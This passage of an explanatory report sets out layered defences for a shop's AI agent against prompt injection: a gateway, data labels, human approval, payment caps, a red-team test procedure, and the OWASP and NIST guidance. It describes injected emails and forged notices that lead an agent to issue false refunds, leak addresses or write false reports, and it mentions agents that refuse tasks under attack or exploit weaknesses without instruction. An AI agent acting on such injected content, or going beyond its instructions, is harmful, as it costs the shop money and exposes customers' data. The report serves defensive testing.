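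All these figures depend on an invented reviewer. The simulation also assumed that attacks on the model could be ranked by strength and that stronger ones always worked better, but this assumption failed when the researchers tried six wordings on the real 1.5B model. One that invoked the document's owner succeeded 50 per cent of the time, while an urgent system notice succeeded 4 per cent of the time. The finding about repeated requests is more reliable, because it follows from the arithmetic for any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes and must answer an unlimited number of requests.

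### Six kinds of harm and seven layers

The next table shows how the shop's layers affect the six examples of harm. It assumes that the shop treats account numbers from emails and names from unsigned notices as untrusted, and that its payment software checks each refund against an order, holds refunds for a week after a change of bank account, and enforces the daily cap. "Stopped" means that even a compromised model couldn't cause the harm if the layer worked correctly. "Reduced" means that the harm becomes less likely or less severe.

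| Layer | Wrong value: coffee machine | Wrong data: neighbour's address | False content: lamp report | Sequence: new account, then refund | Repetition: 300 refunds | Delegated: forged notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| model's resistance | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced | untouched |
| fixed gateway | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| task-specific policy | untouched | reduced | untouched | untouched | reduced | untouched |
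| data labels | untouched | stopped | untouched | stopped | untouched | stopped |
| human approval | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced |
| payment checks and cap | untouched | untouched | untouched | reduced | reduced | reduced |
| holding and undoing | reduced | untouched | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced |

The gateway is useful despite its row, because all six examples are calls that it permits. Without it, the attacker could also issue a refund of 5,000 euros or send email to anyone. The labels look strongest, partly because they also refuse honest requests. For example, a customer who really has changed banks must wait for a person to confirm the new account.

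Of the layers, only the model's resistance, human approval and later correction affect the false report about the lamps. Labels can add a warning that the report relies on unverified emails, but the warning helps only if a manager acts on it. O'Reilly takes a similar position on judgements that no rule can express, such as whether an email is a fraud. The model has to make them, and the company limits the consequences with reversible actions and human review.

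These three layers can also fail together. A reviewer who reads the same invented complaints as the model may believe them too, and then no one will correct the report. Review helps more when the reviewer uses evidence the attacker didn't write. For example, staff could look up whether the people complaining had ever bought the lamp.

The false claim for the coffee machine depends on the same three layers, but the shop can cap its refund losses at a set number of euros per day. It has no comparable limit on what its managers might do after reading a false report. A model that is hard to deceive is therefore worth paying for even behind a good gateway, especially if people will act on what it writes.

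### A test procedure

The shop can test the layers together on a copy of its systems that can't move money or contact customers:

1. **Define the harm.** Describe each harmful result in a way that code can check afterwards, such as "a message to one customer contains another customer's address". Someone other than the policy's author should do this, because the author would probably repeat the policy's mistakes.
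2. **Assume a compromised model.** Replace the model with a script that can propose any call, and search for sequences that produce each harmful result. Try disguised arguments, and look for records that one tool can change and another check relies on. A language model can suggest further sequences, as in the evaluation of Sapien.
3. **Switch layers off.** Repeat the search with each layer off in turn, and then with each layer as the only one on.
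4. **Restore the real model.** Attack it with people or software that revise the text after each failure. For every attack, record which layers it got past, and count proposed and executed calls separately.
5. **Measure utility.** Run a sample of ordinary work with the same settings. Record the tasks completed, the time taken, the approval requests, and the honest customers refused.
6. **Break each layer.** Stop the gateway, remove the labels, and leave an approval request unanswered. In each case, the refund should wait or fail.
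7. **Repeat the tests.** Do so after any change to the model, the tools, the policy or the instructions, and also on a fixed schedule.

Switching off one layer at a time can be misleading when two layers stop the same attack. Both the gateway's ceiling and the payment software's comparison with the order would block a refund of 5,000 euros for a lamp. If either one is off, the other still blocks the refund, so both may look unnecessary. Running each layer alone shows that either can stop the refund, so the shop has a backup if one fails.

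The script in step 2 can't measure the risk of false content, because it can always write a lie in a permitted report, so the search is certain to succeed. The shop has to measure that risk using the real model in step 4 and trials in which reviewers receive some false reports.

An attack can also do damage without a harmful tool call. Tiffany and colleagues point out that an injection may cause an agent to stop working or refuse its task, which no policy on tool calls prevents. The shop should therefore measure task completion under attack as well as in ordinary use.

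Retesting matters because a test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's NIST, has run experiments on hijacking agents. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, the centre concluded that evaluations must keep improving and anticipate weaknesses that are still unknown. AWS recommends automated tests after model updates and regular attack exercises against deployed agents.

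The scheduled tests catch changes outside the company, such as the expiry of a domain on Salesforce's list in the ForcedLeak case. They also counter false confidence. O'Reilly warns that each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer.

### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, publishes a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. Microsoft describes the list's recurring theme as bad outcomes rather than bad output. That fits a test that checks what happened to the shop's data and money instead of judging the model's words.

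The procedure already covers the first two entries, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines them. In "agent goal hijack", malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do, and the attacks on the real model test for that. In "tool misuse and exploitation", the agent misuses legitimate tools because of vague prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. The search for harmful sequences covers much of this.

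The third entry, "identity and privilege abuse", concerns agents that reuse, escalate or leak inherited credentials. It requires an additional test, in which the tester tries a refund with an expired credential, a revoked one and one belonging to another staff member.

The fourth entry concerns the supply chain, including compromised tools. A script that simulates a compromised model doesn't test this, because the tools still work properly. If someone had altered the shop's email tool, the gateway could approve a message to one customer while the tool sent a copy elsewhere. The tester can look for this by comparing the gateway's log with the mail server's record of sent messages.

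### The latest NIST guidance

NIST's recent guidance supports using several layers but doesn't yet provide a finished standard to test against. In October 2026, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE presented ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". To stop a confused-deputy attack, NIST calls for combining controlled delegation, minimal privileges, access decisions by fixed rules, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try.

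The principles also require expiring, revocable access, human involvement when the stakes rise, and a record that the agent can't alter. The shop should also test that record by having the script try to delete or change a log entry. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

Earlier that month, NIST and two US security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to build controls accordingly. This is close to assuming that the model is compromised, though the agencies are mainly concerned with agents that depart from their instructions without an attacker's help.

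The agencies' definition of a control incident covers only "uninstructed" actions. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. A shop that copied this definition into its own reporting rules might therefore fail to record a false refund caused by a customer's email. The shop could still borrow the agencies' idea of recording near misses. If only the last layer stops an attack, staff should investigate it as they would a loss.

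Companies will have to wait for detailed controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI, which a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to call "super intelligence". As of its October update, the project still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases.
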